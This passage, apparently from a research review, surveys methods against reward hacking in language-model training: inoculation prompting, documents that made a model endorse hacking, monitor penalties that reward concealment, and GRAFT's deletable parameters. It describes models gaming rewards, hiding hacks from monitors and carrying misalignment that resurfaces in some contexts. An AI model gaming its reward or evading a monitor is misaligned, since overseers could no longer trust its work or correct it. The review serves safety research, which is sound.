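The most reliable remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested was *inoculation prompting*, which adds a line to the instructions during training that presents the shortcut as acceptable. Jose and Stastny used the same additions, one of which reads "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Their models still learned to hack, but their scores for other misbehaviour were close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

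The usual explanation is that training strengthens whatever tendencies made the rewarded action likely. If the model takes a shortcut it knows is forbidden, those tendencies may include a willingness to act against its developers. But if the instructions permit the shortcut, an ordinary tendency to follow instructions is enough to produce it.

Inoculation can also work when a model learns from examples instead of rewards, where it can prevent the hacking itself. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that a model trained on demonstrations of cheating, with prompts that asked for it, did not learn to cheat. The demonstrations contain the cheating regardless of what the model would have done, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to find the hack and then earns reward for it.

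Permission can speed up the learning of hacks, and it helps only in training that the developer controls. In an outside replication cited by Jose and Stastny, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. Dubiński and colleagues, cited by Højmark and colleagues, found that common remedies for emergent misalignment hid it, so that it returned only in certain contexts.

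Jose and Stastny tried to give a model the permission in advance, so that it would carry over to later training. They trained it on about 56,000 documents arguing that reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws. The model came to endorse this view, defended it in debates and rated hacked solutions more favourably. When it then learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misbehaviour, while the five runs without documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had no effect, the probability that those four runs would have the four highest scores is 1 in 126.

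The documents did influence later learning when they taught a new association between hacking and particular ethical views. Jose and Stastny think the documents failed as an inoculation because the model already associated hacking with bad behaviour. This objection also applies to the grader gap, which relies on synthetic documents too. It is weaker there because a grader's preference for list comprehensions is new information with little to override, and because the gap measures behaviour directly. It applies more strongly to the honesty tests, since models already have associations with lying.

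### Training the cheating into a removable part

With inoculation, developers accept that the model will cheat during training. Penalties are meant to prevent cheating, but as METR pointed out, they can encourage the model to hide it. If honest attempts get an average reward of 0.5, detected hacks get 0 after the penalty and undetected hacks still get 1, the best policy is to hack in a way the monitor can't detect.

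*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward, Turner and colleagues, Anthropic, October 2026) describes GRAFT, a training method that leaves the reward unchanged. GRAFT adds a small set of extra parameters to the network. When a monitor flags an attempted hack, the algorithm uses that attempt to change only the extra parameters, which the developers delete after training. A hack earns the same reward whether or not the monitor flags it, so the model gains nothing by hiding it.

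Deleting the extra parameters also removed some hacks that the monitor had never flagged. One possible reason is that different hacks draw on similar skills. If the extra parameters already supply those skills during training, the rest of the network learns less from an unflagged hack.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) reports that GRAFT reduced or stopped reward hacking in models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters while keeping their improvement on the intended tasks. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, learned from leading models' transcripts without learning to hack, even though some of the transcripts contained hacks. The reinforcement learning experiments used small models and simple monitors, and nobody has yet shown that the method works in a training run the size of o3's.
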